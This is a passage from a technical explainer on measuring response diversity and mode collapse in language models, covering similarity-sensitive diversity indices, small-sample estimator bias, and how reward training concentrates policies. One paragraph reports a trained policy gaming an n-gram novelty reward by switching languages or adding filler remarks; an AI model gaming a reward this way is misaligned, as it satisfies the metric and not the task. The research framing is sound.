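(Zp)ᵢ is the average similarity between a response in style i and a response drawn at random. This measures the style's "ordinariness", which is high if the style is common or resembles common styles. The formula averages ordinariness over responses and takes the reciprocal. At order 2, the result is 1 divided by the expected similarity of two random responses. As the order approaches 1, the result approaches exp(−Σ pᵢ log (Zp)ᵢ). If different styles have zero similarity, (Zp)ᵢ equals pᵢ, and D is the standard Hill number.

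Merging two identical styles leaves D unchanged, and merging two nearly identical ones changes it only slightly. Leinster and Cobbold give the example of three species with shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, where biologists reclassify the third as two species with equal shares. If the two new species are treated as completely different, the diversity of infinite order doubles from 1.67 to 3.33. If they are given a similarity of 0.9, it rises only to 1.75.

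Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, apply a related idea to individual responses, so that nobody has to define styles at all. For n responses, they fill an n × n table K with the similarity of every pair and divide it by n. They then compute

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n. Eigenvalues measure how much of the table's content lies along each of its independent directions, and here they always add up to 1. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, prove that if responses form groups that are identical inside and have nothing in common with one another, the non-zero eigenvalues are exactly the groups' shares. The Vendi Score is then the Hill number of order 1. They also define versions for other orders, because the original score can overlook rare classes.

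To compare the two measures, suppose a policy has three styles: two sympathetic openings with shares of 0.4 each and a direct recommendation with 0.2. The recommendation has nothing in common with the other two. If the similarity between the sympathetic openings is 0.9, their ordinariness is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.76, and that of the recommendation is 0.2. The diversity of order 1 is therefore exp(−0.8 log 0.76 − 0.2 log 0.2) = 1.72. The eigenvalues are 0.76, 0.20 and 0.04, which give a Vendi Score of 1.93. Other similarities give these results:

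| Similarity of the two sympathetic openings | Leinster–Cobbold, order 1 | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.87 | 2.87 |
| 0.5 | 2.08 | 2.59 |
| 0.9 | 1.72 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

Both measures change smoothly from three separate styles to the merged case, which has shares of 0.8 and 0.2. They give different values in between because the Vendi Score counts the remaining difference between the sympathetic openings as a small separate direction, with eigenvalue 0.04.

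These measures take similarity as an extra input and do not obey the transfer principle, so they do not contradict the splitting theorem. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, imagine a pond with one species of newt and two similar species of frog. With the similarities they chose, diversity is greatest when newts make up 47.8% of the animals and each frog species 26.1%. Moving some of the newts' share to the frogs would make the three shares more equal but the pond less diverse. Removing a species can also increase diversity, as when a forest of one oak species and eleven pine species loses one of the pine species.

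### What the similarity function assumes

The difficult choice is now how to set the similarities between styles, rather than which styles to list. Leinster and Cobbold accept that there is no standard way to set similarities and argue that this is an advantage, since diversity depends on which characteristics matter to the observer. In their example, which uses data on six butterfly species of one subfamily in the Ecuadorian rainforest, the effective number of species at order 2 is 3.68 in the canopy and 3.21 near the ground when species have no similarity to each other. If species of the same genus have a similarity of 0.5, the numbers become 2.43 and 2.84, and the ground is more diverse. The canopy number falls further because most of the butterflies there belong to one genus.

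The value of 0.5 was arbitrary, as Leinster and Cobbold admit. Converting distances into similarities also involves an arbitrary choice. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* counts the links between two landmarks in Wikidata, an online database, and converts this distance to a similarity of 1/(1 + distance). Two Viennese churches are three links apart, and each is four links from the opera house, so the similarities are 0.25 and 0.20. Another common conversion, exp(−distance), would give 0.05 and 0.02. Under the first formula, the churches are barely more similar to each other than to the opera house, while the exponential makes all three buildings almost unrelated.

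Encoders can distort diversity estimates if they assign fairly high similarities to unrelated texts. Suppose a policy uses a hundred styles equally and every pair has a similarity of 0.5. The Leinster–Cobbold diversity is only 1.98 at every order, and it would stay below 2 however many such styles the policy added. The Vendi Score for the same policy is 19.4. Both measures are effective numbers, but their values are not comparable.

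The measures also place different conditions on the similarities. Leinster and Cobbold require values between 0 and 1, but cosine similarity, the usual choice for embeddings, can be negative. The Vendi Score accepts cosine similarity but requires that the table have no negative eigenvalues, and a judge's yes-or-no decisions can violate this. Suppose a judge finds response A equivalent to B, and B equivalent to C, but A different from C. If the table records 1 for equivalent and 0 for different, one of its eigenvalues is negative, and the Vendi Score would need the logarithm of a negative number. The Leinster–Cobbold formula still works and gives 1.29 at order 2. The analyst could instead force the judge's decisions into consistent classes, but that brings back the problem of where to draw the lines between classes.

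### Counting words instead of responses

Many studies count words or short sequences of words instead of whole responses, and this can reverse the conclusion. Franca and Tong studied diffusion language models, which write a text by refining all of it in several steps instead of adding one token at a time. Researchers often check such models for repetition by computing the entropy of the tokens within each sample. To test this check, Franca and Tong wrote a program that repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in a fixed order.

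The program outputs the same gibberish in every sample. Yet its token entropy was 5.93 nats, the highest of any generator in the study and above the 5.48 nats of real web text. A Gini coefficient over the 400 tokens would be only about 0.10, because the program uses them almost equally often. Counting whole samples instead gives a single style a share of 1, which is total collapse.

Computing entropy across samples at each position exposes the copying. The tenth token, for example, is the same in every sample, so its entropy is zero. Other patterns can pass several checks at once. A second program wrote random common tokens and then repeated the whole passage. Its output had a token entropy of 5.20 nats, and its samples overlapped with each other barely more than real texts do.

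A policy trained to give diverse responses can also exploit the unit used to measure diversity. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) compares ordinary reinforcement learning with a method that also rewards responses for differing in meaning. In matched runs, the new method raised the percentage of distinct four-word sequences only from 94 to 96, but it raised the number of different responses in ten, as classified by *NoveltyBench*, from 2.28 to 5.49. When the researchers instead rewarded new four-word sequences during training on mathematics problems, the policy often switched to another language or added remarks about how hard the problem was.

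## How many samples does a reliable reading need?

After choosing a list of styles, an analyst has to estimate their shares. The obvious way is to draw N responses to a prompt, count how many fall in each style, and put the observed fractions into an index's formula. The result, called a plug-in estimate, tends to overstate how concentrated a policy is when N is small.

### Why small samples look unequal

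Suppose a policy uses 16 styles equally often, and an analyst draws 16 responses. The chance of getting exactly one response in each style is about one in a million. On average, only about ten styles appear, some of them two or three times. The plug-in Gini coefficient averages 0.50, although the true value is 0.

For Simpson concentration, the size of the error is easy to derive. The plug-in estimate, Σ(n/N)² with n the count for each style, is the chance that two random picks from the sample share a style, if the same response can come up twice. With probability 1/N it does come up twice, and it necessarily matches itself. Otherwise the picks are two different responses, which share a style with probability S, the true concentration. The average plug-in estimate is therefore

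1/N + (1 − 1/N) · S

With N = 16 and S = 1/16, this is 0.0625 + 0.9375 × 0.0625 = 0.121, almost twice the true value. Its reciprocal is 8.3, so a policy with 16 equally common styles appears to have about 8.

Larger samples reduce the error, but at different rates for different measures:

| Responses drawn | Average Gini | Effective number from average Simpson | Effective number from average entropy |
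|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.50 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| 160 | 0.17 | 14.6 | 15.3 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| True value | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The Gini coefficient improves most slowly as the sample grows. It adds up absolute gaps between shares, so chance surpluses and shortfalls never cancel, and when the true shares are equal, its error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. The mean log deviation is even less reliable at 16 responses, because a sample that small almost always misses a listed style, which makes the index infinite.

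### Correcting the estimates

Simpson concentration has an exact remedy, which is to compare only pairs of different responses:

Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

This pair estimator is unbiased, so its average over many samples equals the true value. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a benchmark of problems with several correct solutions. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) gives the same kind of estimator for sums of cubes and higher powers, based on triples and larger groups of responses.

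The plug-in estimate equals 1/N plus (1 − 1/N) times the pair estimate, so both estimates rank two policies with the same number of responses in the same order. The correction matters when sample sizes differ, or when someone interprets a single result as an effective number of styles.

Even then, the reciprocal of an unbiased estimate is biased. Four responses from the 16-style policy all differ in style two-thirds of the time. When they do, the pair estimate is 0, so its reciprocal, the estimated effective number of styles, is infinite.

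A lemma in *Proper losses for discrete generative models* (2022) implies that an index has an unbiased estimator from a fixed number of responses only if it is a polynomial in the shares, of degree no higher than that number. With a fixed list of styles, GE(2) has an unbiased estimator from two responses and GE(3) from three. Entropy, the Theil index, the mean log deviation and the Atkinson indices at ε = 0.5 and 1 have none, because they contain logarithms or roots. The Gini coefficient also has none, because its absolute values create a corner wherever two styles have equal shares, which a polynomial cannot have.

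Entropy does have approximate corrections. *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (Paninski, 2003) shows that the plug-in estimate is too low on average for every distribution except one with a single category. The Miller–Madow correction adds (m − 1)/(2N), where m is the number of styles seen. In the 16-style example, it raises the average estimate from 2.22 to 2.51 nats, against a true value of 2.77. Paninski also proves that the plug-in estimate's average shortfall is at most log(1 + (K − 1)/N) for K styles. With 16 styles, this bound guarantees an average shortfall below 0.1 nats if the analyst has at least 143 responses.

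The Miller–Madow correction helps little when styles far outnumber responses. If 10 responses are drawn from 500 equally common styles, the true entropy is 6.21 nats, but the plug-in estimate cannot exceed log 10, or 2.30 nats, and the correction adds at most 0.45. *A Comparative Analysis of Discrete Entropy Estimators for Large-Alphabet Problems*, which reviews 21 estimators, also finds that a large bias remains when there are few samples relative to the number of categories.

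More elaborate estimators often build in assumptions about the shares. Sosa-Gómez (2026), in *Sample-Conditional Mixtures of Entropy Estimators for Short Sequences*, trained one on uniform distributions. It outperformed the other estimators tested on near-uniform data when there were fewer samples than categories, but on strongly skewed data some of the others were more than ten times as accurate. A collapsed policy is strongly skewed, so an estimator trained this way would be a poor choice for detecting collapse.

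### The Gini coefficient is harder to correct

The best-known small-sample correction for the Gini coefficient addresses a different problem, which is that the coefficient is too low in small populations. *The Small-Sample Bias of the Gini Coefficient* (Deltas, 2003) shows this bias when incomes follow any of three common distributions. One reason for it is that the coefficient cannot exceed (n − 1)/n with n holders, so the usual correction multiplies it by n/(n − 1). In the 16-style example, that would raise the average from 0.50 to 0.53, further from the true value of zero.

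Criminologists face a problem closer to this one when they measure how concentrated crime is across places that outnumber the crimes. Bernasco and Steenbeek (2016), in *More Places than Crimes*, imagine ten places with one crime each, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0. Deleting five of the crimes at random raises it to 0.50. Their adjusted coefficient compares the data with the most equal distribution that whole crimes allow, so it returns to 0. But when there are at least as many events as places, the adjusted and ordinary coefficients are identical, so the adjustment would not change the 0.50 for 16 responses and 16 styles.

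Mohler, Brantingham and colleagues, in *Reducing bias in estimates for the law of crime concentration*, find that the adjusted coefficient is too low when there are very few events. They instead assume that the underlying crime rates follow a gamma distribution, fit it to the counts and compute the coefficient from the fitted curve. In simulations with 1,000 places, this estimate came close to the true value with a few hundred events. However, those simulations drew the rates from a gamma distribution, and style shares may not follow one, especially if a single style dominates.

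Users of a correction also need to check which quantity it estimates. The correction in *On the bias of the Gini estimator* (2025) estimates the Gini coefficient of the counts themselves, which vary by chance even when all the underlying rates are equal. For Poisson counts (the standard model for random events) averaging one per style, that coefficient is 0.52, although the Gini coefficient of the equal rates is 0.

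### Styles that the sample missed

A style that makes up 17 per cent of a policy's responses has a 5 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of 16. Its absence from such a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the policy no longer produces it.

Good–Turing estimation uses the number of styles that appear exactly once, f₁, to judge how much the sample has missed. The estimated chance that the next response belongs to a style already seen is C = 1 − f₁/N, where N is the number of responses sampled. Dividing the number of styles seen by C gives an estimate of the total number of styles. This works well if all styles are equally common, but underestimates the total if the missing styles are rarer than the others. If every response has its own style, C is zero and the estimate is undefined.

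The Chao–Shen estimator applies the same idea to entropy:

−Σ Cp log(Cp) / [1 − (1 − Cp)^N]

where p is the observed share of each style. Multiplying by C leaves room for unseen styles. The denominator is the chance that a style of that size would appear in the sample at all, so each rare style that does appear also stands in for similar ones that don't.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) tested these formulas on language models. It grouped answers by meaning and compared entropy estimates from 10 answers with a reference value from 100. The Chao–Shen estimator had a lower mean squared error than the plug-in estimator in all 20 combinations of model and data set. A variant that also used the similarity between answers did better still.

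Collecting more answers can help more than using a better formula. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo et al., 2026) compared the number of distinct meanings in small samples with the number in 100 answers. With 10 answers, the raw count was off by 3.65 on average, the Good–Turing estimate by 3.30 and the paper's own method by 3.01. With 50 answers, the raw count was off by 1.54 on average, though part of that improvement comes from the 50 answers being a subset of the same 100.

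### Matching the two checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in its training. If an analyst drew 160 responses from one checkpoint and 16 from another, the Gini coefficient could rise from 0.17 to 0.50 without any change in the policy. The analyst can correct for this with a method ecologists call rarefaction, which averages the Gini coefficient over many random subsets of the larger sample, each the size of the smaller one.

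Using equal sample sizes does not remove the bias, because the bias is larger for varied policies than for collapsed ones. Suppose the 16-style policy collapses completely onto one style, which raises the true Gini coefficient from 0 to 0.94. With 16 responses from each checkpoint, the average measured value rises only from 0.50 to 0.94, so more than half of the increase is missed.

Decoding settings, which control how the program picks each token, also have to match. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities of the next tokens and rescales them to add up to 1. If one token determines the opening of a reply in the running example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the untuned model's effective number of openings at order 2 from 4.44 to 3.56. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a probability of p. A top-p of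 0.9 would remove the anecdotes.

With both settings at 1, the responses come from the policy itself. d'Aliberti and colleagues used those values when comparing their trained models. Their estimate of the chance that two correct solutions differ changed by at most 0.010 when they drew 32 responses per problem instead of 8.

### From raw counts to an interval

Suppose 16 responses to one prompt have style counts of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 before training, and 12, 2, 1 and 1 after.

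| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson, plug-in | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| Simpson, pair estimator | 0.167 | 0.558 |
| Entropy, plug-in (nats) | 1.63 | 0.82 |
| Entropy, Miller–Madow (nats) | 1.79 | 0.92 |
| Entropy, Chao–Shen (nats) | 1.83 | 1.10 |
| Number of styles, Good–Turing | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| Gini, same six styles listed | 0.31 | 0.69 |

After training, the pair estimator is (12 × 11 + 2 × 1) / (16 × 15) = 134/240 = 0.558. The estimated rise in Simpson concentration is 0.558 − 0.167 = 0.39.

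*Unbiased estimation of sampling variance for Simpson's diversity index* (2023) deals with the uncertainty of such estimates. If Ŝ is the pair estimate and Q is the corresponding estimate for triples, Σ n(n − 1)(n − 2) / [N(N − 1)(N − 2)], an unbiased estimate of the variance is

[4(N − 2)Q + 2Ŝ − 2(2N − 3)Ŝ²] / [(N − 2)(N − 3)]

This gives 0.0012 before training and 0.0277 after. The standard error of the difference is the square root of their sum, 0.17, so an approximate 95 per cent interval for the rise is 0.39 ± 0.33, or 0.06 to 0.72.

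One prompt is therefore just enough to conclude that concentration rose on that prompt, but not by how much. Even that conclusion is fragile, because the interval relies on a normal approximation that is rough for 16 responses. Entropy separates the checkpoints more clearly, with the Miller–Madow estimates falling by 0.87 ± 0.53 nats. The variance of an entropy estimate is approximately the variance of −log p across responses, divided by N.

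Economists' standard errors for inequality indices would not be suitable here. *A Theil-Like Class of Inequality Measures, Its Asymptotic Normality Theory and Applications* (Mergane, Kpanzou and colleagues, 2018) derives them for the Theil, Atkinson and generalised entropy indices, but assumes a random sample of people with known incomes. Here, a fixed list of styles takes the place of the people, and the styles' shares are uncertain.

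An analyst who tests 100 prompts and reports the one with the largest change should expect about five of the 95% intervals to exclude zero by chance, even if training changed nothing. A result for one prompt, however precise, is weak evidence about the others.

### Averaging over prompts

To measure a change across many prompts, the analyst should estimate it for each prompt and then average the estimates. Pooling the responses first would mix repetition within a prompt with differences between prompts. Pooling only pairs of responses to the same prompt would avoid that, but would give some prompts too much weight. In a study of correct solutions, a prompt with 16 correct responses has 20 times as many pairs as one with 4. For this reason, d'Aliberti and colleagues weight prompts equally.

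Their measure requires at least two correct responses to a prompt, so training can change which prompts qualify. By default, they average each policy over its own qualifying prompts, so a difference between policies can partly reflect a change in the set of prompts. Using only prompts that qualify for both policies would avoid this but would leave out the hardest prompts.

A bootstrap over prompts then gives an interval for the average change. With 100 prompts, the analyst draws 100 at random, allowing repeats, averages their changes, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95 per cent of the averages. Each prompt's results from the two checkpoints stay together. The differences between prompts already include the noise from having few responses to each, so the analyst need not resample responses as well. Resampling them would also bring back the bias that the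 pair estimator removes, because a response drawn twice would match itself.

For a fixed total number of responses, the pair estimator gives a smaller margin with many prompts and few responses to each. Suppose the shares in the worked example were the true ones for a typical prompt, and the true change varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.20. With 1,600 responses from each checkpoint, the margin would be about ±0.05 for 100 prompts with 16 responses each, and about ±0.08 for 25 prompts with 64 responses each.

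The plug-in versions of entropy and the Gini coefficient need more responses per prompt, because averaging over prompts reduces noise but not bias. With 16 responses per prompt, the estimated Gini coefficient of the 16-style policy would still average 0.50 over a million prompts, with a very narrow bootstrap interval centred on the wrong value.

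## Why does training on reward concentrate a policy?

The policy that best satisfies the RLHF objective is usually more concentrated than the reference policy, so even perfect training would narrow the policy. Real training can narrow it further than the objective requires, because the algorithm learns only from responses the policy already tends to give.

### From small leads in reward to large leads in probability

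The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. In a comparison of two responses, a and b, the rescaling cancels:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp[(r(a) − r(b))/β]

If two responses earn equal rewards, tuning leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. If one earns more, its probability relative to the other grows exponentially with the gap in reward. The same is true of two styles, provided that all responses in a style earn the same reward.

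Suppose the reference policy uses two styles equally often and raters prefer the first 60 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in reward is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. With the KL penalty coefficient β at 0.1, tuning multiplies the ratio of the first style to the second by exp(0.405/0.1), about 58, so the first style's share rises from 50 to 98 per cent.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove a general rule for two outcomes. The tuned probability of each is proportional to π_ref · p^(1/β), where p is the fraction of raters who prefer it. In the example this gives 0.6¹⁰/(0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰), which is again 98 per cent. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so tuning raises the raters' preferences to a power between 10 and 100. Starting from two equally common styles, the majority style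 ends up with these shares:

| Raters' preference | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 to 48 | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80 to 20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Only β = 1 reproduces the raters' split. The same rule applies to more than two options if p is the fraction of raters whose favourite is a given option and a multi-option version of the Bradley–Terry model fits their preferences. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how best to reduce income inequality, in which four policies receive 55, 20, 15 and 10 per cent support. If the reference model gives the four equal probability and β is 0.1, the tuned model would choose the most popular one 99.996 per cent of the time.

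They also argue that RLHF would settle on one of two synonyms even if people barely cared which was used. The table shows that this depends on β. With a preference of 52 to 48, the favoured word becomes almost totally dominant at β = 0.01 but reaches only a 69 per cent share at β = 0.1. An exact tie leaves the shares unchanged.

Amplifying the majority can also be useful. Slocum and colleagues used preference data in which raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time, and they note that much of this disagreement is probably random noise. Where disagreement is noise, favouring the majority cancels errors, as a vote would.

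When rewards vary within a style, the style's tuned share is proportional to its reference share times the average of exp(r/β) over its responses. Tuning therefore favours styles of uneven quality. Suppose every response in one style earns 0.5, while half the responses in another earn 0.4 and half earn 0.6. Both styles average 0.5, but with β at 0.1, tuning multiplies the ratio of the uneven style's share to the other's by 1.54. If the two styles were equally common before tuning, the uneven one rises to 61 per cent.

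### Does the direction of the penalty matter?

GX-Chen and colleagues, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, treat the exact solution as a target that training approaches. They identify two common settings in which this target does not give high probability to every high-reward response.

In the first setting, rewards vary and β is small. If β is 0.001 and two responses start out equally common, one that earns 0.1 more reward becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. In the second setting, all correct answers earn the same reward, as is usual in RLVR, where a program checks them. Training then preserves any existing imbalance among correct answers, so one that was 15 times rarer than another stays 15 times rarer at every value of β.

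Other researchers attribute the concentration to the direction of the KL divergence. RLHF penalises KL(π ‖ π_ref), known as reverse KL, while forward KL swaps the two policies. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on tuning image generators, points out that reverse KL does little to stop a policy from abandoning a style, because a response that the policy never gives adds nothing to the sum. In an example in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), a policy keeps only one of the base model's two modes, which gives a reverse divergence of 0.689 nats and a forward divergence of 8.31. With β at 0.1, the reverse penalty would subtract only 0.07 points from the policy's reward.

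*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) therefore proposes training with forward KL, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have neglected the choice of divergence as a remedy.

GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the usual intuition comes from fitting a simple curve to a complicated target. A single bell curve cannot match a target with two peaks, so the direction of the divergence determines whether it covers one peak or spreads over both. A language model is flexible enough to match both peaks, whichever direction is used. In the RLHF objective, changing the direction of the penalty changes the target itself. With a forward penalty, the target is

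π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Equal rewards again leave the reference ratio unchanged.

When raters prefer one of two styles 60 to 40, the forward target gives the majority style 89 per cent of the probability at β = 0.1 and 98.8 per cent at β = 0.01. Both the forward and reverse targets are lopsided, but as β falls, the minority style's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β under the forward penalty and exponentially under the reverse one.

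*Beyond Mode Collapse* uses forward KL differently, to pull the policy towards a target built from the rewards of sampled responses. This can stop the policy from missing a style that the target includes, but it cannot add variety that the target lacks, since a policy that exactly matches a target split 98 to 2 will also be split 98 to 2.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* guarantees that every response keeps a nonzero probability. That still holds in the 60 to 40 example with a reverse KL penalty and β = 0.01, but the minority style's share is only about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸.

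### When every index must rise

If reward never falls as reference probability rises, the tuned policy given by the exact solution majorises the reference policy. Any inequality index that satisfies symmetry and the transfer principle therefore cannot be lower for the tuned policy than for the reference policy.

To prove this, we number the styles from most to least common under the reference policy, putting the higher-reward style first when shares tie. Let pᵢ be the reference shares and wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/β). By assumption, neither pᵢ nor wᵢ increases with i, so the tuned shares pᵢwᵢ/Z don't either. The k most common styles are therefore the same before and after tuning.

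Let P be the combined reference share of these k styles, A the average of w over them and B its average over the rest, both weighted by reference share. No w in the first group is smaller than any w in the second, so A ≥ B. The rescaling factor is Z = P·A + (1 − P)·B, which lies between B and A. The combined tuned share of the top k styles is

P · A/Z ≥ P

The inequality holds for every k, which is the definition of majorisation. If any two rewards differ, the inequality is strict for at least one k, so every index that strictly obeys the transfer principle rises. Entropy and every Hill number of positive order fall for the same reason.

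Concentration keeps increasing as β falls and the penalty weakens. Lowering β is equivalent to tuning the already tuned policy on the same rewards, and the more common styles still receive at least as much reward as the rarer ones, so the same argument applies. If the reference policy uses all styles equally, the condition that more common styles receive at least as much reward holds whatever the rewards are.

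The condition fails when raters prefer a rare style, and an index can then move the wrong way. Suppose the reference shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the rarer style earns 0.1 more reward:

| β | Share of the common style | Share of the rare style | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.072 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.036 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
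| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.47 |

As β falls, inequality first drops to zero and then rises. Near β = 0.036 the two styles have swapped shares, a change the Gini coefficient does not detect. An analyst who compared only the reference policy with the policy at β = 0.05 would correctly conclude that tuning at that β had made the policy more varied, but would have no warning that a weaker penalty leads to collapse.

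According to GX-Chen and colleagues, the crossing point, where two responses are equally likely, occurs when the rarer one's reward exceeds the other's by β times the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities. They tested this in a simulation with 100 possible outputs, where two groups of outputs had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and the better group was rarer. The formula gives a switch at β = 0.132, and the policy's preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

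Real policies have many styles, and reward may favour some common styles and some rare ones. In that case the proof does not guarantee that training will make the policy either more or less concentrated. The proof is most relevant if annotators tend to prefer typical text, because common styles will then often receive higher reward.

### How training picks a winner

Many recipes omit the KL penalty, so all policies that always answer correctly score equally on their objective. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, learning from the policy's own samples tends to find solutions with a small KL divergence from the starting policy even without the penalty. Among policies that give only correct answers, the one with the smallest divergence keeps the starting policy's probability ratios among those answers. If the tendency were strong enough, removing the penalty would do little harm to variety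 among correct answers.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, find a force in the other direction. They analyse an idealised policy that adjusts a separate score for each outcome so as to increase its average reward. Let aᵢ be the advantage of outcome i, which is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. The ratio of two outcomes then changes at the rate

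d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Two equally good outcomes have the same advantage, a, so the right-hand side becomes a(pᵢ − pⱼ). As long as the policy sometimes does worse than these two outcomes, a is positive and the more common outcome's lead grows. The lead grows faster as it gets larger, because the policy samples and reinforces that outcome more often.

In Sinha and colleagues' formula, every advantage is zero when every outcome earns the same reward, so the ratios between outcomes' probabilities stop changing. In that case, the formula does not support their conclusion that collapse is inevitable even with equal rewards. The probabilities of equally good outcomes diverge only while the policy still produces worse ones.

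Suppose a policy starts with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20 on two correct answers and 0.50 on a wrong one. Let q be the leading answer's share of the correct responses, initially 60 per cent. Solving the equations shows that (2q − 1)³/[q(1 − q)]² grows in proportion to the odds of a correct response. As a result, q rises to 69 per cent when accuracy reaches 90 per cent, 83 per cent at 99 per cent accuracy and 97 per cent at 99.99 per cent accuracy. With a KL penalty, the optimum would keep q at 60 per cent. Training without the penalty moves the policy towards a single correct answer, but slowly, so a run that stops early may lose only part of its variety.

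In practice, algorithms estimate these updates from small samples, which adds randomness. GRPO draws a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) trained a toy policy with three correct outputs and no KL penalty. Even when all outputs began equally likely, GRPO concentrated on one of the correct ones. Sinha and colleagues' equation predicts no divergence from an exact tie, so chance must have created the first lead, which training then amplified. Because the reward didn't favour any correct output over the others, a collapse of this kind cannot show which style a reward favours.

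An outcome can also gain a lead because there are more ways to reach it. In a grid experiment by Sinha and colleagues, two end points earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. The policy reached both early in training. By the end, almost all its attempts ended at the one with 35 paths, even though the objective included a term that encouraged exploration. An idea that a model can phrase in many ways may have a similar advantage over one with few phrasings.

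*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that training has two related biases. Correct responses with a higher starting probability are more likely to gain probability, and the size of the gain is proportional to the starting probability. The second bias does not by itself reduce variety among correct answers. If two correct answers grow from shares of 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.60 and 0.40, their ratio is still 3 to 2. Variety falls only if the more common answer's share grows by a larger factor.

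### Why rare styles seldom recover

A style that has become rare may not appear in the training samples. If its share is π and the algorithm draws a group of K responses, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ. For a share of 0.001 and a group of 16, this is 1.6 per cent. When the style is missing from a group, the algorithm reinforces correct responses in other styles, and since probabilities must add up to 1, the missing style tends to lose share.

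A style far below a share of 1/K can still recover if a lucky draw reinforces it, so Lochab and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they say it cannot. But each drop in its share makes such a draw less likely, and a training run may visit a prompt only a few times.

The loss of variety can also spread between prompts, because the same network answers all of them. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning reduced the variety of answers even on questions the model had not solved. The exact solution does not predict this spread because it treats each prompt separately.

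One remedy is to pay more for rare answers. Sinha and colleagues divide the reward for each outcome by its frequency in the group, which cancels the advantage of being common. They tested this with a small Google model, Gemma-3 4B, on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid answers. The table shows the percentage of valid answers that each trained model found:

| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with rescaled rewards |
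|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16 | 44 |
| Block structures | 32 | 90 |
| Logical expressions | 10 | 61 |

The large gains suggest that the advantage of common answers matters in real language models. Rescaling the rewards also makes the objective's optimum more even, so the gains do not show how much of the original loss came from the dynamics alone.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) suggests another remedy, which is to train only on problems for which the model has no observed successes. This raised the chance of solving a difficult problem at least once in 256 attempts above the base model's. Training on problems that the model already solved at higher rates lowered that chance, and the decline was larger for easier problems. The model had little left to learn from those problems, but training on them could still concentrate it on fewer solutions.

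### Telling the optimum from the dynamics

When all correct answers earn the same reward, an inequality index can help separate concentration due to the optimum from concentration due to other causes. At the optimum with a KL penalty, correct answers keep the same probability ratios as in the reference policy, so an index computed only over correct answers should not change. Any lasting rise must come from something else, such as common answers being reinforced more often or luck in sampling. An index computed over all answers would not isolate these causes, because reducing the probability of wrong answers also changes the shares.

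GX-Chen and colleagues came close to running this test when they asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer that was either 1 or 2 and rewarded both answers equally. With ordinary KL penalties of various strengths, all but one run settled on a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. The optimum cannot explain the runs that settled on 2, because it never reverses which of two equally rewarded answers is more likely.

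The optimum probably contributed to the collapse in the other runs, though. GX-Chen and colleagues also added a bonus for rarer correct answers, just large enough to make all correct answers equally likely at the optimum. For reference shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and β at 0.01, the bonus would be only 0.014 points of reward. With it, many runs gave the two answers almost equally often. If the dynamics alone had caused the collapse, such a small change to the target would probably not have helped so much.

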